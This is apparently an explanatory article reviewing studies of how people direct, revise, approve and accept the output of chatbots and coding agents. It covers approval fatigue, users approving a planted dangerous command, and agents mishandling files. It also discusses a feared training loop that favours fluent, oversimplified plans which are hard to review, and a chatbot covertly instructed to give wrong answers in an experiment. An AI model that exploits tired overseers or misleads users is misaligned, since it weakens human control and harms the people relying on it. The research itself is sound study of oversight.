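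Shao and colleagues interpret that last change in two ways. In their results, they describe people as examining the output most closely before relying on it. In their discussion, they worry that oversight gets weaker where it matters most, because people understand the output but change and criticize it less. The kind of task may also explain the change. High-stakes conversations are most common in legal and financial guidance, where a person may want to know what a clause in a contract means and have no text to edit. Asking about the clause is sensible then, and it doesn't show whether the person is more or less careful than someone rewriting a client email. Separating these explanations would require comparing similar tasks at different stakes.

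The "adapt" label can also overstate how much a user contributes. In the team's example, a user asks for a comic video script about "the NK" and gets one about North Korea. The user replies "NK as in Night King", meaning the *Game of Thrones* character, and the chatbot writes a new script. The user's own input is only a five-word correction, and the chatbot does all the rewriting. Shao and colleagues summarize the engagement figures as people transforming output instead of copying it, but the 60 percent could include many conversations like this one.

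The logs also don't record what people do after the chat ends. Shao and colleagues note that real verbatim use is probably lower than their figures, because people may edit the text afterwards. Ana's cut to the restaurant money, for example, would be missing from the data because she made it in her own spreadsheet. Errors in the other direction are also possible, since someone who reads an answer, decides it is useless and closes the window leaves the same log as someone who pastes it straight into an email.

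People's habits also varied by country. Shao and colleagues compared 19 countries with at least 2,000 conversations each, using an index of how ready governments are to use AI. In countries that scored higher, more people asked questions to understand the output (a correlation of 0.54) and fewer used the output directly (−0.46). The chatbot taught at about the same rate in every country, which suggests that the difference lies in how people use it. However, people in different countries may also bring it different tasks, and 19 countries is a small sample.

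### When the conversation goes wrong

Shao and colleagues use the word friction for anything that slows a person's progress toward their goal, including a wrong answer, a misunderstanding or a vague request. The classifier found it in 49.7 percent of conversations. In 42.0 percent of those, the person and the chatbot both contributed, typically because the person left something out and the chatbot guessed wrong. The chatbot alone caused the friction in 38.6 percent, more often because it couldn't do what the person asked than because it made something up. The person alone caused it in 19.4 percent.

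People responded actively in 78.7 percent of the conversations with friction. In about half, they corrected the chatbot or supplied what was missing. In another 22.3 percent, they tried the request again in a different form. Passive responses included changing the subject and, in effect, telling the chatbot to fix the problem itself.

When people challenged the chatbot's reasoning, the friction was productive in 81.5 percent of cases, meaning it led to clarification, learning or better output. The figure was 80.3 percent when they asked for something simpler, 76.8 percent when they corrected a factual error and 61.8 percent for direct repairs in general. Rewording a request was less reliable. It was unproductive in 19.8 percent of cases, and in 40.4 percent when the person had removed an image before trying again.

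This doesn't show that people would do better if they challenged the chatbot more, though they might. People who challenge its reasoning have usually spotted something wrong with it, and people who know that much would probably do well anyway. The classifier also judged whether the friction was productive from the transcript alone, and an exchange may look like progress even when a person disputes a correct answer and the chatbot changes it.

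An active response can also involve little thought. Shao and colleagues count it as active when someone pastes in a file that the chatbot couldn't open or pressures the chatbot to drop a refusal. A mistake counts as friction only if the person or the classifier detects it, so the half of conversations without friction includes an unknown number of undetected errors.

### Anthropic's five patterns

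Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, instead sorts conversations into five types, which the March edition describes (Anthropic, 2026). In a *directive* conversation, the person hands over a complete task, such as translating a document. In a *feedback loop*, the person asks for changes to the result, such as a more casual version of an email the chatbot has edited. Anthropic groups these two as automation. The other three count as augmentation, in which the AI adds to what the person can do. They are *task iteration*, where the person and the chatbot develop something over several rounds, *learning*, where the person wants an explanation, and *validation*, where the person asks for feedback on their own work. Ana's budget would probably count as task iteration.

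In *Which Economic Tasks Are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) first applied the scheme to more than four million conversations, classifying 57 percent of use as augmentation and 43 percent as automation. Automation exceeded augmentation for the first time in August 2025. By November, according to the technology news site The Decoder, augmentation was ahead again, 52 percent to 45, and the directive share had fallen from 39 to 32 percent. The trade publication PPC Land reported an augmentation share of 53 percent for February 2026.

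Shao and colleagues also use the word "augmentation", for levels H3 to H5 of their scale, which covered about 82 percent of the conversations in their sample. The way people use chatbots is unlikely to have changed that much between February and late April.

Feedback loops account for part of the gap. In November, 45 percent of conversations were automated and 32 percent were directive, so about 13 percent were feedback loops. Counting them in the other category would change the split from 52–45 to 65–32. This could be justified because a person who asks for a more casual email has started the task, judged the draft and decided what to change. The argument against it is that "make it more casual" contributes very little.

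Directive conversations probably explain much of the rest. They made up 32 percent of the November sample, whereas Shao and colleagues put only 18.2 percent of their sample at H1 or H2. Anthropic would call a request to translate a contract directive, because the person has delegated the entire job. But the chatbot needs the contract to do that job, so a classifier based on necessary human input might label the conversation H4.

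How much people direct Claude also depends on the product they use. In the June edition of the Index, Anthropic (2026) compared blog posts that people wrote with Claude in chat and Cowork with ones they wrote in Claude Code. The requests were similar, but the median conversation in chat and Cowork took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. Across all kinds of output, Claude had more freedom to decide in Claude Code, and about two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same tasks. Shao and colleagues left Claude Code and Cowork out of their sample, so it shows people directing the chatbot more than a sample of all use would.

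People who have used Claude for longer seem to direct it more. In the March edition, users who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely than newer ones to hand over a task with a bare instruction and more likely to iterate. Their conversations also succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, or 3 to 4 points when Anthropic compared similar tasks. They may have learned from practice. But Claude judged whether the conversations succeeded, and people who signed up early and got little out of it had probably stopped using it by then.

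### Directing more and questioning less

In a separate study, *The AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) started from a list of 24 things people do when they use a chatbot well. Eleven of them can show up in a conversation, such as clarifying a goal, giving an example, checking a fact or questioning the chatbot's reasoning. A Claude model marked each of the 11 as present or absent in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026.

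In 85.7 percent of the conversations Anthropic studied, people built on earlier answers instead of accepting the first one and moving on. That is much higher than any figure in the Economic Index, but Anthropic included only conversations with several rounds, which excluded everyone who asked one question and left.

In conversations where they iterated, people were also 5.6 times as likely to challenge the chatbot's reasoning and four times as likely to point out missing context. Anthropic advises people to treat the first response as a starting point, though it notes that these findings are only correlations. Some of the pattern may arise simply because longer conversations give people more opportunities to question something.

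The more interesting result concerns the 12.3 percent of conversations in which Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, an app or a piece of code. These are the differences from other conversations:

| What the person did | Difference when Claude made an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Provided examples | +13.4 |
| Iterated | +9.7 |
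| Questioned the reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |

People gave more direction but did less visible checking. Anthropic suggests that people may question a polished result less because it looks finished. It also says that they may test artifacts elsewhere, for example by running the code, or that facts may matter less when someone is designing a web page. Researchers can't tell from the logs which of these explanations are correct.

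Ana couldn't check the result of her conversation about the Polish pension letter, but a classifier would very likely label that conversation human-led. She does check her running plan, which the classifier would label as left to the AI.

### Asking the chatbot to decide

Some people hand over judgements about their own lives. Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for this in 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025 (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026). They define a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The team could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

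The researchers looked for three kinds of distortion potential in chatbot conversations. *Reality distortion* potential arises when the chatbot could mislead someone about the facts, for example by agreeing that the neighbors are spying on them. *Value judgement distortion* potential arises when someone asks the chatbot to settle moral questions, such as whether a partner is a bad person. *Action distortion* potential arises when someone lets the chatbot make personal decisions or write the messages that carry them out. A small Claude model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind.

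Sharma and colleagues compared the ratings with human ratings and found that more than 95 percent were within one level. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Their screening step kept almost 90 percent of the relevant conversations.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two were rarer. The rates were higher when Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases, and they varied by subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds, compared with about 5 percent for health and wellness and under 1 percent for software development.

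These subjects overlap with the ones where people appear most in control on the Human Agency Scale. People left the work mostly or wholly to the AI in only 4.9 percent of conversations about personal medical guidance, yet health is one of the areas where Sharma and colleagues most often saw people at risk of giving up their own judgement. Both findings can be right, because someone with a medical worry has to tell the chatbot a lot about themselves but may then accept whatever it concludes.

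Most people in these conversations asked for what the chatbot gave them. In the 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe action distortion potential, the chatbot most often supplied a complete script, and people commonly accepted it with a word like "perfect". Objections were relatively uncommon, though more frequent than when people asked for moral verdicts. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential were rated positively more often than average, possibly because people like being agreed with or want someone else to decide. Sharma and colleagues point out that deferring isn't harmful in itself, but becomes harmful if a person ends up with false beliefs or acts against their own values.

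They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a person expressing regret or acting on a false belief. They found signs of harm involving people's actions in 0.018 percent of conversations and involving their beliefs in 0.048 percent. These are probably underestimates, because a person who regrets sending a message has little reason to return to the same chat and say so. Some people did return after sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and wrote that "it wasn't me".

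In one group of conversations, people asked the chatbot what to say after each message from someone they were dating, often for 50 to 100 exchanges or more. It gave them the wording, the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying. It couldn't have written the next message unless the user relayed what the other person had said, so a classifier that checks for necessary human input might well have labeled these conversations human-led.

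## Iteration with little or no human input

People who asked a chatbot how to answer each message from a date at least told it what the other person had written. Someone can have an equally long conversation while telling the chatbot almost nothing. Whether the work still improves then depends largely on whether the model gets the missing information from another source.

### Coding an eight-turn conversation

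Jonas, a hypothetical choir treasurer, asks a chatbot to plan the choir's summer party. It suggests a barbecue in a park. He types "make it better", and the next plan has a caterer, a marquee and a jazz trio. He replies that the budget is fixed at 400 euros. The chatbot drops all three and asks members to bring salads, but its answer breaks off in the middle of the shopping list. He types "continue" and the chatbot sends the rest, which makes eight turns in total, four of them his.

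Jonas's first turn contains a little input of his own, the occasion and the group. "Make it better" contains none. He asks for something different without saying what, and he could have typed it without reading the plan. The 400-euro budget is his own input, a constraint that the chatbot couldn't have known and that changed most of the plan. "Continue" adds nothing. Two of his four turns contain input of his own, and only the one about the budget responds to anything in the plan.

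Suppose Jonas had typed "try again" instead of mentioning the budget. The log would still contain eight turns and three further iterations, but after his opening request he would have typed only six words, none of them about the party. He could go on like this for 40 turns, and someone who counted only turns or requests for changes would take him for an engaged user.

This coding measures what the chatbot had to work with, which can differ from how much Jonas thought. He may have typed "continue" because he had read the plan closely and was happy with it. He could also have pasted in an email from the choir's chair without reading it, which would count as own input but involve no reasoning.

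### Students who instruct and repeat

Saqr, Misiejuk and López-Pernas (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration or obedient and often clueless AI*, coded real conversations in a similar way, using those of 49 students on a network science course at a European university. A network here is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges), such as countries connected by trade. In four increasingly difficult assignments, students had to get a language model to generate a network that met certain requirements. The first asked for at least 20 nodes and 50 to 100 edges, and the last for a network resembling one the student had built for a final project. Students handed in their conversations, and each assignment received a grade from 1 to 10 for how suitable the network was.

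The researchers gave each of the 289 prompts one or more of six codes:

| Code | What the student does | Share of prompts | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Gives a general order, such as to write code that prints the network | 88.6% | 100.0% |
| Specify | Sets a requirement, such as the number of nodes | 84.3% | 97.5% |
| Context | Gives background, such as what the nodes stand for | 39.2% | 82.8% |
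| Disagree | Objects to the output or asks for a correction | 21.0% | 20.5% |
| Request | Uses polite wording | 20.6% | 35.3% |
| Agree | Approves of the output | 4.6% | 5.7% |

They then used transition network analysis, which lists the codes of each conversation in order and counts how often one code directly follows another. Dividing each count by the total number of steps leaving the first code gives a probability, which is drawn as an arrow in a diagram. After "Disagree", for example, the next code was "Specify" 52.5 percent of the time and "Instruct" 33.9 percent. The method assumes that each step depends only on the one before it.

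About 84 percent of conversations began with "Instruct", and most other codes led back to "Instruct" or "Specify". Saqr and colleagues call this pattern "instruct, serve, repeat". Students gave an order, the model complied, and students gave another, with little negotiation over the problem.

The diagram is weaker evidence of repetition than it seems, because one prompt can contain several codes in a row. The 289 prompts contained 726 codes, so about 72 percent of the steps between codes happened inside a single message. An arrow from "Instruct" to "Specify" may mean only that a student ordered a network and gave its size in the same sentence. The conversations were also short, with an average of about 2.4 prompts. Saqr and colleagues report an average of 5.95 prompts, but that is the number of codes per conversation. Some students did give repeated orders over long threads, but most did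 not. In the longest quarter of conversations, students disagreed more and gave less context.

Most of these prompts contain the student's own input by the standard applied to Jonas, because a required number of nodes is a constraint the model didn't have. However, students could copy many of the constraints, such as "at least 20 nodes", from the assignment sheet without thinking about networks. One student's complaint that a list had only 100 edges does show that the student had looked at the output.

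Students' grades had no clear relation to how they prompted. The correlation between prompt length and grade was 0.04, and the sequences of high and low achievers didn't differ significantly. Saqr and colleagues suggest that AI may blur the difference between stronger and weaker students. That would be unsurprising here, since the model had generated the network being graded. The grade doesn't show how well the student understood the network.

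Students working on a more open problem did more than give orders. In *Exploring Human–AI Collaboration Patterns in Design Problem Solving*, researchers coded 36 postgraduates' conversations with a chatbot into six design activities and found three patterns. Some students kept cycling between exploring, justifying and framing the problem. Others alternated between exploring and evaluating. A third group mostly gathered information and did little to justify or evaluate it, the pattern closest to "instruct, serve, repeat".

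The tasks may explain the difference, because a student with a design problem has to decide what the problem is, whereas the network assignments already defined much of it. The coding schemes may also explain it. Saqr and colleagues had no code for giving a reason or reframing the problem, so a student who did either would have appeared under "Context" or "Specify".

### Revising without new information

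When Jonas types "make it better", the model has only the same request and training as before, plus its own draft. It has to find the draft's faults without his help.

Whether revision without human input improves a model's answers depends on how many were correct to begin with, how often the model fixes wrong answers and how often it spoils correct ones. Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct before a revision, *f* the share of wrong answers that the revision fixes and *h* the share of correct answers that it spoils. After one round, the share of correct answers is *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*f*. If a revision fixes 20 percent of wrong answers and spoils 10 percent of correct ones, a model that starts at 70 percent correct drops to 69 percent, while one that starts at 40 percent rises to 48 percent. If these rates stay constant, repeated rounds move both models towards *f*/(*f* +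 *h*), or about 67 percent.

In Self-Refine, a method from 2023, a model criticizes its own answer and then rewrites it. Its developers reported large gains. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) recounts that by 2024, other researchers had found that models often failed to improve their reasoning this way without outside feedback. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve AI-written code, points to one reason for the early gains, which is that Self-Refine used more calls to the model than the unrefined answers it was compared with. When researchers let a model write the same number of programs from scratch, repairing its own code often had only a modest advantage and sometimes had none.

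*Contextual Drag* (2026) makes a similar comparison with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Accuracy gradually fell as the model repeatedly revised its own solutions, but rose steadily when it solved each problem several times independently and the most common answer was used. The paper attributes the decline to mistakes in earlier drafts, which make similar mistakes more likely in the next attempt. GPT-OSS-20B was among the models most affected, so others may lose less accuracy. Still, someone who is unhappy with an answer may do better to ask again in a new chat than to type "try again" in the old one.

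The effect also occurs with questions that need long answers. In *FinLFQA* (2025), a test of such questions in finance, every model did worse after revising its answers using its own feedback.

Many current models also revise their reasoning before they show an answer, so a further request to "improve it" may achieve less. However, *Beyond Passing Tests* found no study of code quality that compared the two kinds of revision with the same amount of computation.

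### Twelve rounds of "improve it"

Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, tested something close to Jonas's conversation. They gave four models 50 tasks each in scientific ideas, programming and difficult mathematics, then asked for eleven revisions. The models got only vague instructions to improve, refine or better the answer in some conversations, and a direction in others, such as making an idea more practical or code easier to read.

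Vague requests tended to produce more text without making it better. Code from Claude Sonnet 4 grew more than 40-fold. When working on ideas, the small model Llama-3.1-8B ended up mostly repeating phrases from its earlier answers. Specific requests moved the result in the intended direction. For example, Claude's ideas became clearer and more feasible when it was told to make them practical.

The models' first programs were usually their best. In one condition, Claude solved 90 percent of the programming tasks on its first attempt, but pass rates often fell close to zero by the fourth turn. This drop is probably much larger than any Jonas would see, because after the first turn the models received only their latest answer and the instruction, not the original problem. In ordinary use, a chatbot can usually still read the first message.

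In mathematics, by contrast, Claude's accuracy rose from 32.4 to 45.2 percent over the twelve turns, and with the instruction to elaborate on each step it reached 76 percent. That instruction adds none of the user's own thinking, since it would fit any solution, but it may let the model work out something it had skipped. The size of the gain is somewhat doubtful, because Llama-3.1-8B reached 82 percent with the same instruction, ahead of the much stronger Claude, and a Gemini model did the grading.

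Extra turns may also make models perform worse. Javaji and colleagues cite 2025 simulations by Laban and others in which models did 39 percent worse on average over several turns than in a single turn, mainly because they became less reliable rather than less capable.

For code, a revision can look like an improvement while making a program less safe. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, took ten programs that experts and analysis tools had found free of vulnerabilities, meaning flaws an attacker could exploit. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, revise each program ten times under each of four instructions, with no person checking in between. After five rounds, critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6 percent. These are the totals over all ten rounds:

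| Instruction | Vulnerabilities | Critical vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Improve speed or memory use | 124 | 37 |
| "Improve this code" | 67 | 14 |
| Improve security | 38 | 7 |

The vague request did less damage than the requests for features or speed. When a person asks for a new login method, they give their own input and the model acts on it, but the longer program has more places for errors. In one program, the first request for efficiency led the model to remove a check that kept data within its allotted memory. The person hadn't mentioned that the check had to stay.

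More precise instructions are therefore no substitute for checking the model's work. Asking for secure code helps but doesn't guarantee it. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) followed 96 chains of revisions with GPT-4o and found that security still got worse in 28.6 percent of cases when the model was explicitly told to harden the code.

### When another round helps

Shukla and colleagues began with programs that had no known vulnerabilities, so revision could introduce vulnerabilities but had no known ones to fix. Revision had better results in *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025), where between a quarter and a third of the programs that five models wrote were insecure at first. When the models criticized and revised their own code for security, the share of secure programs rose by 6.0 percentage points in the first round, 1.7 in the second and 1.0 in the third. One model repaired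 nearly 8 percent of its insecure cases in the first round and introduced new problems in fewer than 1 percent. Later rounds sometimes undid earlier repairs.

A focused critique can help when there are many mistakes and the model can recognize them. Outside information helps more dependably. For example, a failed test shows that a program is wrong, and often where, which the model may not have been able to see from the draft. According to a survey cited in *Beyond Passing Tests*, self-correction works mainly when this kind of feedback is reliable.

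Tests that the model writes for itself are less reliable, because they may share the program's misunderstanding of the task. On one set of Python problems, tests generated by a method called Reflexion had a false-positive rate of 16.3 percent, where a false positive is a wrong program that passes. A model also has to be good enough to use the feedback. In *FinLFQA*, a small Llama model improved with comments from a much larger one, but an even smaller model didn't. *Feedback Friction* (2025) finds that models don't fully use feedback even when its writer has the correct answer.

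This information doesn't have to come from the person. If Jonas's chatbot could look up prices, the prompt "make it better" might well produce a plan with accurate costs. His reasoning would still be absent, but the process would no longer be the closed loop that nobody in the German survey chose.

The choir has 400 euros, a fact the chatbot couldn't look up. Only someone in the choir can provide that information, and the more a system can do between human turns, the fewer chances they have to mention it.

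### When the person's turn becomes an approval

A coding agent can read files, run commands and test its own code, so it gets a lot of new information without input from the person. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the person wrote about four prompts, and the agent took around ten actions after each one. A classifier attributed about 70 percent of planning decisions, such as what to build, to the person, but only 20 percent of decisions about how to carry out the plan.

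People who send few prompts can still be thinking carefully, since an expert may put into one message what a novice spreads over several. Users whom the classifier rated as experts got about 12 actions from each prompt, compared with five for novices, and their sessions succeeded more often.

Between prompts, though, many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. The person's whole turn is then a click on "allow", which authorizes the action but gives the agent no other information. After many requests, people may start approving them without looking, which researchers and developers call approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity name it as a core weakness of asking for approval.

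Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because a careful person would also approve 97 percent if only 3 percent were objectionable. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced one permission request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

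Testers may have been less careful than they would be at work, since none of the code was theirs. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the figures to explain why an automated check would replace most permission requests. The fall from 17 to 5 percent fits approval fatigue, although people who get through 50 requests may simply be those who click faster. But fatigue from the session can't explain why about five in six testers approved the dangerous command early on. They may already have been in the habit of approving requests, or may not have understood the command.

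An agent's request for permission can be hard to understand because of how it is worded. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions without review, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what would happen. For instance, a request to run a setup script shows the script's name but not what it will do to the user's files. Because the collection contains only failures, it can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

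Many people avoid permission requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. In the automatic review mode of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, only about 7 percent of chats interrupt the user.

People may also grow less careful when they review finished work. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second. Comments per review fell by 22 percent from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over roughly the same months, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

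Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains this, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. However, code that a reviewer is happy to approve usually needs fewer comments, so these two changes would occur together even if every review were careful. The agents also received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved.

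Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more favourable account of experienced users, concluding that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. New Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of the agent's working stretches that users interrupted rose from 5 to about 9 percent.

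Some of that rise would happen anyway, because a person who has approved every step has less reason to interrupt. The reasons for interrupting are more informative. In 32 percent of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or a correction, which is the most useful kind of human input. The figures don't show how many problems people missed while the agent kept going.

People also push back more when an agent presents a plan than when it asks permission to run a command. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of permission requests. They can judge a plan against their own goals. A plan that included a jazz trio would give someone in Jonas's position a reason to mention the 400 euros, while a request to email a caterer might not.

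### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, cited earlier on skill loss under automation, make a stronger claim about agents, that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to do their own work while judging whether each of the agent's actions is correct, safe and in line with the plan. The agent also produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so people fall back on quick judgements. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. As people get less practice at the work itself, they become worse at noticing when such shortcuts fail.

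This makes the 39 percent figure for rejected plans less reassuring, because reviewing a plan carefully is useful only to the extent that the agent follows it.

The claim covers both attention, which can fade within an afternoon and return after a break, and skill, which fades over months. The experiment with paid testers supports the claim about attention, but only for one kind of task. The claim about skill is plausible, but the evidence for it is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on research into extended use of AI and automation, including a study that measured weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay with AI differs from supervising an agent, and weaker connectivity during a task doesn't establish that a skill has been lost.

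Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize while they are under way. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to settle into good habits. The rise in interruptions among experienced users gives the objection some support, since it suggests that people do find new ways to supervise agents.

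Another objection is that better explanations and records of what the agent did will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, along with better interfaces for checking agents. But reading an explanation takes attention, which a tired person is already running out of, and a wrong explanation may make them more confident. No interface can make up for the fatigue of approving actions all day or for not knowing the subject.

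The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at making AI systems behave as people intend. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this will happen. They also point out that developers train models partly on people's approval. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training could favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make careful review even harder.

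They present this feedback loop as a possibility, and no study they cite traces the whole loop. It depends on developers counting every click on "allow" as a sign that the user wanted the action, a mistake they could easily make. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they decide on permission requests. The paper advises developers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may only have been tired of being asked.

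## Accepting or checking the chatbot's answer

Accepting a chatbot's answer may leave no record, unlike approving an agent's command, which takes a click. To detect acceptance, Shaw and Nave instructed a chatbot to give some wrong answers. When people asked it for help and got a wrong answer, they submitted that answer about three times out of four.

### Seven puzzles and a rigged chatbot

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. They preregistered the experiments by recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. Each participant solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people question the first answer that comes to mind.

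In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. The right answer is 5 cents; if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Shaw and Nave used reworded puzzles because many people have seen the originals.

In the first experiment, 121 people in a university laboratory worked on puzzles alone, while another 238 had a chat window with GPT-4o next to each puzzle. They could ask it anything or ignore it. Hidden instructions, varied at random from puzzle to puzzle, made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. It behaved normally on every other subject.

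People who worked alone solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0 percent when it was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong, so wrong advice left them worse off than no advice. They were also more confident in their answers, rating their confidence at 77.0 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 65.3 for people who worked alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People whose chatbot was wrong more often were not significantly less confident.

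### Two figures for accepted wrong answers

Press reports give different figures for how often people in these experiments accepted wrong answers because the figures cover different sets of data. In the first experiment, people who asked the chatbot and got a wrong answer submitted it as their own 79.8 percent of the time, which *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (Constantin, 2026) rounds to 80 percent. Other reports give 73.2 percent, the rate across all three experiments and a small online replication. In the remaining cases in this combined data, people rejected the wrong answer and either solved the puzzle (19.7 percent) or still got it wrong (7.1 percent).

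People never opened the chat on almost half of the puzzles, and neither figure includes those puzzles. With those included, people in the first experiment consulted the chatbot and accepted its wrong answer on about 42 percent of the puzzles where it would have given one.

The chatbot also misled fewer than 80 percent of the people it gave a wrong answer, because many people reach that answer by themselves. Someone who thinks 10 cents, asks the chatbot and reads 10 cents counts as having accepted a wrong answer, though they would have given it anyway. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points over all puzzles. If it affected only people who opened the chat, their accuracy fell by about 27 points. On that assumption, out of 100 people who asked and got a wrong answer, about 80 submitted it, but the advice kept only about 27 from solving the puzzle.

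Shaw and Nave count each accepted wrong answer as cognitive surrender and each correct override as offloading. An accepted wrong answer shows overreliance but not necessarily surrender, because some participants may have worked through the puzzle, made the usual mistake and taken the chatbot's answer as confirmation.

### Time pressure, payment and feedback

The second experiment had 485 participants, about half of whom had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one randomly chosen puzzle. On that puzzle, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. Under the time limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3 percent of puzzles when it was right and 12.1 percent when it was wrong, compared with 20.4 percent when it was wrong among those with unlimited time.

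People with a time limit opened the chatbot slightly less often than people without one, and they accepted its wrong answers about as often (72.3 percent compared with 74.6 percent). The time limit mainly hurt people who rejected a wrong answer, because they often failed to find the right one in time.

In the third experiment, with 450 participants, about half earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer. They also learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Among people who asked the chatbot and got a wrong answer, the share who rejected it rose from 20.0 to 42.3 percent. They didn't just become suspicious of everything, because they also followed right answers slightly more often. Accuracy rose in every situation:

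| Condition | Puzzle without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Shaw and Nave conclude that payment and feedback reduce surrender without eliminating it. However, the table shows no sign that the damage from wrong advice shrank. The unpaid group scored about 12 points lower with wrong advice than without the chatbot, and the paid group scored about 19 points lower. Paid participants rejected more wrong answers, but they could also solve more puzzles by themselves, so their scores had further to fall. The scores without the chatbot are rough, since they come from one puzzle per person.

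The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Outside a laboratory, people often have a lot at stake but rarely learn within seconds whether they were right.

### System 3 and the people who followed it

Shaw and Nave explain these results with System 3, their term for an AI's reasoning. They define it as external, automated, data-driven and dynamic, meaning that it responds to the person as they go. In older theories, people deliberate when they notice a conflict or feel unsure about an intuition. According to Shaw and Nave, a ready answer from System 3 can replace the intuition and remove the doubt that would have led the person to deliberate. In the extreme case, which they call autopilot, a person passes the question to the AI and returns its answer without thinking about it. A surprising answer can have the opposite effect and make someone think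 again.

The experiments don't show that an AI is a third system of thought, because they didn't test whether people would accept the same wrong answers from a classmate or an answer sheet. If people accepted those just as readily, ordinary advice-taking would explain the results.

People who trusted AI more were the most likely to accept its wrong answers. In the first experiment, each additional standard deviation of trust made the odds of accepting one about 3.5 times as high. People with high fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were the least likely to accept wrong answers, and each additional standard deviation of it cut the odds to about a quarter. People who enjoy effortful thinking also did better when the chatbot was wrong. In the first experiment, this was partly because they asked it less often, as they weren't reliably better at rejecting a wrong answer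 once they had asked. When all the experiments were combined, they were reliably better at rejecting wrong answers too.

The result for trust is hard to interpret because participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles. Someone who has just copied seven answers from a chatbot may report trusting it partly because they copied them.

### Giving up "I don't know"

The puzzles measured whether people were right, but a careful person can also decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments on declining to answer, with 3,132 participants. Each person was asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in an Italian animated film. They could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

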